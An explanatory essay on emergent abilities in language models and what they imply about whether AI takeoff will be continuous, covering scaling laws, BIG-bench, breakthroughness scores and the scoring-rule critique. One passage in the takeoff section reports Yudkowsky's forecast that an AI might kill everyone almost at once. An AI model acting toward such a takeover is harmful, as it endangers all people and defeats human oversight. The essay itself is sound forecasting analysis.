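# Emergent Abilities in Language Models as Evidence about Takeoff Continuity

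## The question and the terms needed to follow it

An emergent ability is one that the larger models in a family of language models have but the smaller ones lack, and that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted. In an early example, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the next-largest model in the family got fewer than 10 per cent right. Some writers conclude from such cases that AI could pass abruptly, with little warning, from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Others argue that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests, and conclude that AI will improve gradually. The matter remains open enough that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both emergent abilities and the objection to them.

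Both conclusions are forecasts about the course of history drawn from test scores, and most of the difficulty lies in the steps between the two. To follow those steps, the reader needs a few terms from machine learning and a few from the debate about the future of AI.

### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words; for GPT-3, Brown and colleagues put the average at about 0.7 words per token. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and their probabilities add up to one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. The model's answer to a sum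 is whatever tokens it produces after the question.

During training, the model makes such predictions on existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures the remaining error. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose the text runs "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. With a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11, and with 0.01 it would be 4.61. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens, and lower is better. Some report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have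 a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

The loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text, so it measures how well a model predicts text in general but doesn't show which tasks the model can do. For example, few tokens in ordinary text are answers to addition problems, so a model could go from getting almost all sums wrong to getting almost all of them right while its loss barely changed.

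Scale is the size of the training effort, and researchers measure it in three ways: the number of parameters, the number of tokens in the training data, and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into the prediction, and the other four go into working out how to change the parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The next-largest model in the family has 13 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, which gives about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so GPT-3 took nearly fourteen times as much compute.

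A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to scale. (Researchers also fit such formulas to scores on particular tasks.) Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as data did not run short, the loss followed

L(N) = (N₀ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, and N₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula is a power law, and on a graph with logarithmic axes it makes a straight line. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent is smaller still, about 0.05, so that ten times the compute, spent in the best way, takes only about 11 per cent off the loss. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the trend for compute by another two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it.

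Kaplan and colleagues point out that the line must eventually level off, because text is never perfectly predictable and so the loss cannot reach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines a scaling law in which the loss approaches a constant, L∞, and only the excess over that constant shrinks as a power of scale. It also notes that slopes differ between experimental settings, and treats the law as a local description of the data, not a theorem. There is no agreed explanation for why the loss falls as a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason unclear. Confidence that the smooth curve will continue rests on the wide range over which it has already held.

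The largest GPT-3 model used fourteen times as much compute as the second-largest. According to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, that increase should lower the loss by roughly 12 per cent. The estimate is rough because it assumes the best division of compute between parameters and data, which OpenAI did not use for every model in the family. Between the same two models, however, the share of correct three-digit additions rose at least eightfold. The dispute about emergence begins with this mismatch between a small improvement in loss and a large improvement in task score.

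### Takeoff, speed and continuity

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) established much of the vocabulary, measured takeoff by its duration. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, he counted from when AI reaches human level to when it reaches superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes his scheme this way: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts itself describes takeoff as AI's change from a small source of influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Capability and influence can diverge, because a very capable system that nobody has put to use has little influence.

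Duration does not describe the shape of the path. A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through slightly lower levels of capability before reaching each new one, without a large jump above the earlier trend. It is discontinuous if such a jump occurs. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports the central forecast from researcher Tom Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff. AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes markedly superhuman within a year after that. The post compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for a skier to survive. Davidson is far from certain of the three years. Assuming AI reaches general human ability by 2100, he gives a 25 per cent chance in *What a compute-centric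 framework says about AI takeoff* that going from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks takes less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it takes ten years or more.

Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a continuous one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a continuous takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a discontinuous one.

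### Christiano's test

The best-known test of takeoff speed still uses the label "slow". It comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows at just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The test is therefore whether the world economy will spend some years growing at an intermediate rate, already without precedent, before growth becomes explosive.

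A path can pass this test and still be alarming. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical economy in which AI output triples every year and AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output grows by 2 per cent a year and that the two are equal in year 0.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
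|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 92 | 1 | 94 | |
| −3 | 94 | 4 | 98 | 5% |
| −2 | 96 | 11 | 107 | 9% |
| −1 | 98 | 33 | 131 | 23% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 52% |
| 1 | 102 | 300 | 402 | 101% |

Output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, before it first doubles within a single year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. The path is also continuous, because AI output stays on its trend throughout. But growth rises from 5 per cent to over 100 per cent in four years, and AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the economy at the start of that period.

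Steady growth in AI output passes the test only if output roughly triples each year or grows more slowly. If it grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people did, and world output would have risen by only about a fifth over the previous four years. The test would count this as fast even though the growth curve is perfectly smooth. The same post concludes that AI can develop slowly as a technology and still appear fast in the output figures, because it contributes little to output until shortly before it contributes most of it. Anyone can check Christiano's test against public statistics, but it measures the pace of economic change, so a fast result does not establish a discontinuity in AI.

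Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first because he thinks developers will build somewhat worse versions of very powerful AI before the real thing, and those versions will already change the world a great deal. But he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could take off very quickly, expects no such intermediate period. In a discussion with Christiano (2021), he predicted ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone almost at once.

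Yudkowsky remarks in the same discussion that some step in any process is continuous on some level, but that the world may change abruptly anyway. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year when it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year when it goes from 66 to 200. A claim that progress will be continuous therefore has little content unless it specifies which quantity is meant, whether loss, test scores, world output or the power to do harm.

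### Four meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" is also ambiguous, because a change can be sudden along several different axes. GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly with scale: on a graph of eight finished models ordered by size, the score rose steeply between two neighbouring models. The graph doesn't show change over time, so it would look the same if OpenAI had trained the models in a different order or all in the same month. These two models were also far apart in size, and the graph can't show what a model halfway between them would have scored.

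A change can also be sudden within a single training run, where the model's size is fixed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before the change, earlier text did little to help the models predict later tokens. In a run as long as GPT-3's, that window would be less than 1 per cent of the training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes a sudden drop in training loss from grokking, in which performance on unseen examples improves abruptly long after the training loss has settled.

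Most people, however, see AI progress one model generation at a time, and a generation is usually a large step. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. If an ability had improved steadily over that range, it would still have seemed sudden to someone who had used only those two models. The size of the surprise depends partly on when a developer chooses to train and release its next model.

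Calendar time matters most for takeoff because governments and researchers need months and years to react. Converting a jump in scale into a length of time requires knowing how quickly developers add scale. A developer that doubled its compute every year would need almost four years to cross the fourteenfold step between the two largest GPT-3 models. With a tenfold increase every year, the same step would take about fourteen months.

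Evidence that a change is sudden in one of these senses is therefore not necessarily evidence that it is sudden in another. An ability that appears over a narrow range of compute may take years to emerge if compute grows slowly. People may also be surprised by an ability in a new release even if it improved gradually with scale. Similarly, even if the scoring rule fully explains an apparent jump and the ability improves smoothly with scale, that doesn't tell us how quickly developers will scale up their models.

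## What an emergent ability is and how it was first measured

Most later work uses the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey by researchers mainly at Google. An ability is emergent under this definition "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Wei and colleagues also describe a typical curve, where performance stays near chance until scale reaches a critical value and then rises well above chance.

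The definition strictly requires only that the ability be absent from smaller models. The survey presents unpredictability as a consequence of that absence, but this follows only if the prediction is made by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If every small model scores zero, the extrapolation is also zero. A researcher who measured something else, such as the probability that the small models gave to the right answer, might still have predicted the ability.

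The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on what counts as "present", and GPT-3's three-digit addition is a hard case. The model with 175 billion parameters gets 80 per cent of sums right, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports 8 per cent for the one with 13 billion and 1 per cent for one with about 6 billion. Random guesses would almost never be right, so 8 per cent is far above chance, and Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges at 13 billion parameters. But a model that gets eleven sums out of twelve wrong can hardly add in the ordinary sense, and someone who wanted to use a model for addition would say 175 billion.

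Even the place where the curve is steepest depends on how growth is measured. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the score grew about eightfold while the size only doubled. Between 13 and 175 billion, the score grew tenfold while the size grew more than thirteenfold. The curve is therefore steeper in the first range when growth is measured as a ratio, but steeper in the second when it is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in size, with about 24 points in the first range and 64 in the second.

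### Four properties often run together

Writers use "emergent" for at least four properties, and an ability can have any of them without the others.

A rise in a score is sharper when a smaller increase in scale takes it from near chance to high. It is unpredictable when nobody can say beforehand at what scale it will come. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) combines the two properties by calling a task emergent when performance "unpredictably surges" at a specific scale, whereas Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) lists them as separate observations. Either can occur without the other. Water boils sharply, but at a temperature known in advance, and a score might rise gradually over three orders of magnitude of compute but start to do so at a scale nobody expected.

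*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes forecasting which abilities a model of a given size will develop from forecasting the full range of abilities that language models could ever develop. Good forecasts of scores on existing tests would help little in forecasting the full range, because they cover only abilities that someone has thought to test.

Novelty is ambiguous too, since an ability may be new to the models or only to the people who study them. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, is an example of the latter. Its discovery in GPT-3 surprised people but required no increase in scale. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that researchers found the capacity only several months after the model's broad release.

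Finally, some writers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it. Much of the evidence comes from few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model answers a new case without further training. Models aren't explicitly trained on the tasks in these tests, yet their performance on many of them improves smoothly with scale, so a lack of specific training doesn't imply a jump. A jump can also occur with specific training. Wei and colleagues list an experiment in which researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions, and writing out the steps helped only models with at least 40 million parameters.

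Sharpness and unpredictability are the properties of emergent abilities that matter most for takeoff. The more sharply an ability rises, the less scaling it takes to get from a harmless system to a capable one. People also get less warning when the rise is harder to predict.

### Looser and stricter definitions

Wei and colleagues adapted their general idea of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, who drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972). Steinhardt calls any qualitative change emergent if it results from a quantitative increase, and reserves "phase transition" for cases in which the change is sharp. One of his sharp cases is uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only above a critical mass. The specialization of labour in a growing population is also emergent, but gradual. Wei and colleagues drop this distinction and call the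 qualitative change itself a phase transition.

GPT-3's addition is emergent by Steinhardt's definition, because a model that can add differs in kind from one that can't. It may also be a phase transition, but three scores aren't enough to show how narrow the rise was. Steinhardt expected further scaling to keep producing surprises, but someone can accept that AI has many emergent abilities in his sense and still expect a continuous takeoff, because an ability can be emergent without a phase transition.

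A much stricter standard comes from complexity science, the study of how many interacting parts produce collective behaviour. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that emergence requires a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. An engineer, for instance, can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. Under this standard, a jump in test scores is not enough to establish emergence, and the change need not be abrupt.

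They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new internal organization that allows a simpler description.
- The system reorganizes rapidly at a critical point.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It discovers a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

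Krakauer and colleagues think claims of emergence in language models need especially strong evidence. In a crystal, order arises from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. They call a language model a "knowledge-in" system because training adjusts each parameter individually to fit a vast body of human text, so an impressive result may reflect what was already in the text. They also think a jump in scores can have an ordinary explanation. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last component is in place, so its score would jump when that component was added, but they would not call the jump emergent.

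To establish that three-digit addition meets this standard, someone would have to find a compact procedure for adding inside GPT-3 and show that it produces the answers. OthelloGPT, a model that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board without being trained to do so. The case falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition because the researchers did not scale anything up, but a compressed model of the board could meet the condition on compression. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to say that it does, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they find only weak evidence that the network relies on it to predict legal moves.

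This stricter definition helps us understand networks but doesn't settle anything about takeoff. A network could reorganize gradually, and an abrupt rise in a dangerous ability would matter even if nobody found a compact mechanism behind it.

### The original evidence

Earlier in 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the contrast between loss that changes smoothly and abilities that appear abruptly in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They compare it to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average.

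Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives two examples. The first is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which guessing yields 25 per cent. Versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. The second is a family of Google models that write short computer programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

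Wei and colleagues gathered many more cases. The table shows the few-shot abilities they list individually, with the size and training compute of the model at which each one emerged. The last two columns, derived from their list of models, give the next-smaller model in the same family and the ratio of the two models' training compute. Chinchilla is another DeepMind model, and PaLM is Google's.

| Ability | Family | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Next-smaller model | Ratio of compute |
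|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.4 billion | 5 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion | 2 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 14 |
| Relating concepts such as compass directions to a world laid out in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 14 |
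| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 14 |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion | 43 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion | 43 |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion | 66 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion | 9 |

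On seven of these nine abilities, performance stayed flat until the largest model in the family. Each of the seven therefore has only one high score, and there is no larger model to show whether the rise continued or levelled off.

Flat performance across model sizes can be misleading, as the Word in Context benchmark shows. GPT-3 scored no better than chance with a single worked example, even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance at a larger scale without that change.

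The same ability can also appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM had also used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Comparing smaller and larger models therefore makes sense only within a family of models with similar designs and training data.

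### BIG-bench and its score for emergence

The 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. BIG-bench was the largest source of early evidence, and it let people ask how common emergence was. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of its tasks by the shape of their performance curves. They judged 67 tasks emergent, 25 of which first rose with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. Another 58 improved smoothly, no model beat chance on 45, and the remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted no pattern.

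About a third of the tasks were emergent, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting relied on judgement about what "near-random" means. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the most famous example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, and several simple arithmetic tasks were classed as smooth.

The creators of BIG-bench had a numerical alternative. Their "breakthroughness" score, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also use, compares the whole change in performance with the typical step from one model to the next:

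breakthroughness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does, and negative if it comes from a smaller one. Using the median keeps a single large step from inflating the denominator.

Suppose five models of increasing size score 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60. The range is 0.58. The steps between successive models are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.56, and their squares are 0.0001, 0, 0.0001 and 0.3136. The median of the squares is 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01, so the measure is 0.58 / 0.01 = 58. If the models instead score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the range is 0.4 and every step is 0.1, so the measure is 4.

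The formula separates these two series well, but it has weaknesses. Multiplying every test score by the same number leaves the result unchanged, so a rise from 0.0002 to 0.006 can get as high a value as a rise from 0.02 to 0.6. If more than half of the steps are zero, the denominator is zero and the result is undefined. When all steps are equal, the result is the number of steps, which makes values hard to compare between families with different numbers of models.

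The choice of cut-off is another difficulty. Berti and colleagues report that a later critique of the emergence claims counted only values above 100, so it would have rejected even the series that gives 58. They suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify, giving the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. That series looks like a jump, but its value is only 8.5, so any cut-off in their proposed range would exclude it. The value is low because, with so few models, the median step is already 10 points.

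Numerical scores and human judgement don't always agree either. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench team found high breakthroughness for a task on the periodic table of elements. Wei and colleagues judged that the same task improved smoothly.

A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't account for scale. It treats the step between two neighbouring models the same whether the larger is twice or sixty times the size of the smaller. Suppose the developers of the five models that gave 58 had trained three more between the fourth and the fifth, with scores of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.46. The smallest and largest models would perform as before, but four of the seven steps would now be 0.14, making that the median, and breakthroughness would fall from 58 to about 4. A high value can therefore mean either that an ability appeared sharply or that no models of intermediate size were trained.

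### What a gap between models can show

The early curves had wide gaps between model sizes where the scores rose. Gopher's score on MMLU went from roughly chance at 7.1 billion parameters to 60 per cent at 280 billion, an average of about 22 points per tenfold increase in size. Google's program-writing models gained 7 points when their size doubled, or about 23 points per tenfold increase. The two rises were about equally steep on average, but Gopher's looks far more dramatic because DeepMind's next-smaller model was so much smaller.

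An average of this kind sets a minimum on sharpness but no maximum. If the score rises continuously between two models, the curve must somewhere be at least as steep as the straight line joining them, and it could be far steeper over a short stretch.

Testing only the versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters leaves a 26-fold gap in size. Addition scores of 1 per cent at the smaller size and 80 per cent at the larger fit a gradual rise and a sudden jump equally well. The odds of a correct answer could rise by a factor of about 3.6 with each doubling of size, which would give scores of 29 per cent at 50 billion parameters and 59 per cent at 100 billion. The score could also stay at 1 per cent up to 150 billion parameters and then jump to 80 per cent.

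The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 per cent, which rules out the curve that stays flat up to 150 billion and is somewhat higher than the 3 per cent that the gradual curve would give. Most of the improvement came between that model and the full-size GPT-3, which is about thirteen times larger. Extrapolating from the near-zero scores of the smallest models would have missed this large improvement. But the scores don't establish a threshold, or show that a slightly smaller GPT-3 would have been unable to add.

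Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, make the same point about the early studies in general. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises quickly can look like a break. They filled the gaps with data from 77 publicly available models in 21 families. The denser data followed smooth S-shaped curves on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

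These curves plot performance against general capability rather than compute. Ruan and colleagues estimated each model's general capability from its results on other tests, because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute. Within a family, this capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so performance probably also changes smoothly with compute. The denser data are evidence against a true break in these four abilities, but they don't show that the abilities develop slowly, because a smooth curve can still be steep.

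Testing more model sizes would also leave the role of chance unclear because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, researchers usually plot a single training run at each scale. If runs that differ only in their random seed can succeed or fail at a task, a jump between two models may be partly due to chance. Separating the effects of chance and size requires many runs at the same size, which is prohibitively expensive for large models.

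## Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

The rule for scoring answers can make a gradual improvement look abrupt, as can wide gaps between model sizes and chance differences between training runs. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that exact match, which gives credit only when an answer is identical to the target, could make a series of small improvements appear as one large one. They called this at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose between options. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned the suggestion into a mathematical argument and tested it on language models and image networks.

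Opinions still differ about how much apparent emergence the scoring rule explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes apparent emergence as mostly disappearing under continuous scores, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases.

People use the argument to support three separate claims: that the jump is absent from the model's probabilities, that it is unimportant, and that it is predictable. The first claim does not imply the other two. A jump that is absent from the probabilities could still matter a great deal to someone who needs a fully correct answer, and it could still surprise everyone if nobody knew how to work out the score from the probabilities.

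### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the scaling laws. They suppose that the loss on the correct tokens falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (c / N)ᵃ

where c and a are positive constants. The exact formula is only for illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, undoing the logarithm gives that probability:

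p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

As the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the scoring rule is exact match. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)ᴸ

A different rule would score each answer by how many of its tokens are wrong. The expected number is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two rules for answers of 5 and 20 tokens.

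| Probability per token | 5 tokens: fully correct | 5 tokens: expected wrong | 20 tokens: fully correct | 20 tokens: expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 81.8% | 0.2 |

When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected number of errors in a 20-token answer falls from ten to six, but the exact-match score stays near zero. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected number of errors falls by less than two, but the score rises by 70 percentage points.

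Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, because the answer may be a single token. On these tests, the model's answer is usually the option to which it gives the highest probability. With two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.49 scores 0 on the question, and at 0.51 it scores 1. The Brier score, which for a two-way question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, would only fall from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues use this argument to account for jumps on classification tasks, which Wei and colleagues had thought the scoring rule could not explain.

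However, the step occurs on each question separately, so a test's average score jumps only if the model crosses the halfway mark on many questions at about the same scale. If the crossings were spread over a wide range of scales, the average would rise gradually even under the all-or-nothing rule.

### What the formula leaves unexplained

On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, requiring longer answers moves the accuracy curve to the right without changing its shape, which is not obvious from the table. Under the power law, accuracy equals exp(−L(c/N)ᵃ), so quadrupling the answer length L has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor. If the loss halved with every doubling of size, for example, a model would need two more doublings to get 20-token answers right as often as it previously got 5-token answers right. The curve for long answers looks sharper because the smaller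 models on the graph now lie on its flat bottom part. The curve for short answers has the same flat part, but at model sizes too small for anyone to have plotted.

How steeply accuracy rises depends on how quickly the loss on the answers falls. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between the two largest models. In the formula, L times the loss is the negative logarithm of the accuracy, so this product must have fallen by 91 per cent, from 2.53 to 0.22. The overall loss on text is estimated to have fallen by about 12 per cent between the same two models. If the loss on the answers had also fallen by 12 per cent, accuracy would have risen from 8 to only 11 per cent.

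Exact-match scoring alone therefore can't produce GPT-3's jump from the gradual improvement described by the general scaling law. The models must also have improved at addition far faster than at predicting text in general.

That faster improvement may still have been fairly even. If each sum has three tokens, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent at about 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters correspond to per-token accuracies of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The biggest rise still comes last, but it also covers by far the biggest increase in model size. The middle model no longer appears to be failing, and someone who had seen the first two per-token figures would have had good reason to expect further progress.

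### How a small test hides rare successes

A small test set makes the bottom of the curve look flatter than it is. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1 per cent. A model with a 0.7 probability of getting each token right answers a 20-token question correctly about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has a 92 per cent chance of scoring zero on that test, and a 45 per cent chance even on a test with 1,000 questions. A model with a probability of 0.5 per token would succeed about once in a million attempts. The two models would probably both score zero on the 100-question test, although the first is more than 800 times as likely to answer a question correctly.

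Schaeffer and colleagues treat this lack of resolution as a second cause of apparent emergence, after the metric itself. Their third is that developers train few large models, so the steep part of the curve has hardly any points.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The first test used GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI let outsiders query four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the jump appeared when the correct answer had four or five digits.

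They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Under this measure, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. The models and their answers were the same, so the difference must have come from the scoring.

Next they kept exact match but generated more test questions. Every model now scored above chance on both tasks, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do them. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, as the formula pᴸ implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

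Berti and colleagues dispute how much this proves. They note that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues call the match with their formula qualitative but don't test it statistically. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graphs with more test data. On that axis, a rise from 10 to 100 per cent takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so a large improvement at the top can look like one modest step among several. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on some of these problems still goes from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 at the largest size.

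They are right that the improvement remains large. But the logarithmic axis is useful for finding out whether the small models were improving at all. The small models were improving, but they scored zero because the test was too small to detect it.

Another objection is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetical skill. If the right answer is 9724 and the model answers 2724, the edit distance is one token but the answer is wrong by 7,000. This objection is weaker against Schaeffer and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the outputs changed abruptly, not how good the wrong answers were. A more serious problem for them is that a model can reduce its edit distance by learning to reply with a number of the right length, even if it guesses the digits, so some of the early improvement may have little to do with addition.

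The experiment also tested no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it could have missed a sudden change in that range. It is good evidence of hidden progress among the small models, but poor evidence about the shape of the curve where most of the rise took place.

### The pattern across BIG-bench

Outsiders could not query most of the other model families, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any reasonable scoring rule, while a jump created by the scoring should appear only under particular rules.

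Schaeffer and colleagues applied the breakthroughness formula to every available combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's contributors preferred for their tasks ever passed the cut-off of 100, though a lower cut-off might have included more. They also checked the list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the original survey, had compiled by hand. The jumps on that list appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps.

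The figure of 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most BIG-bench results used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics had no effect. BIG-bench also often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps generally did not appear under the other metrics, which is more persuasive.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some curves will look like jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to about 88,000, and few tasks use every metric. Even with far fewer combinations, some jumps could still be accidental.

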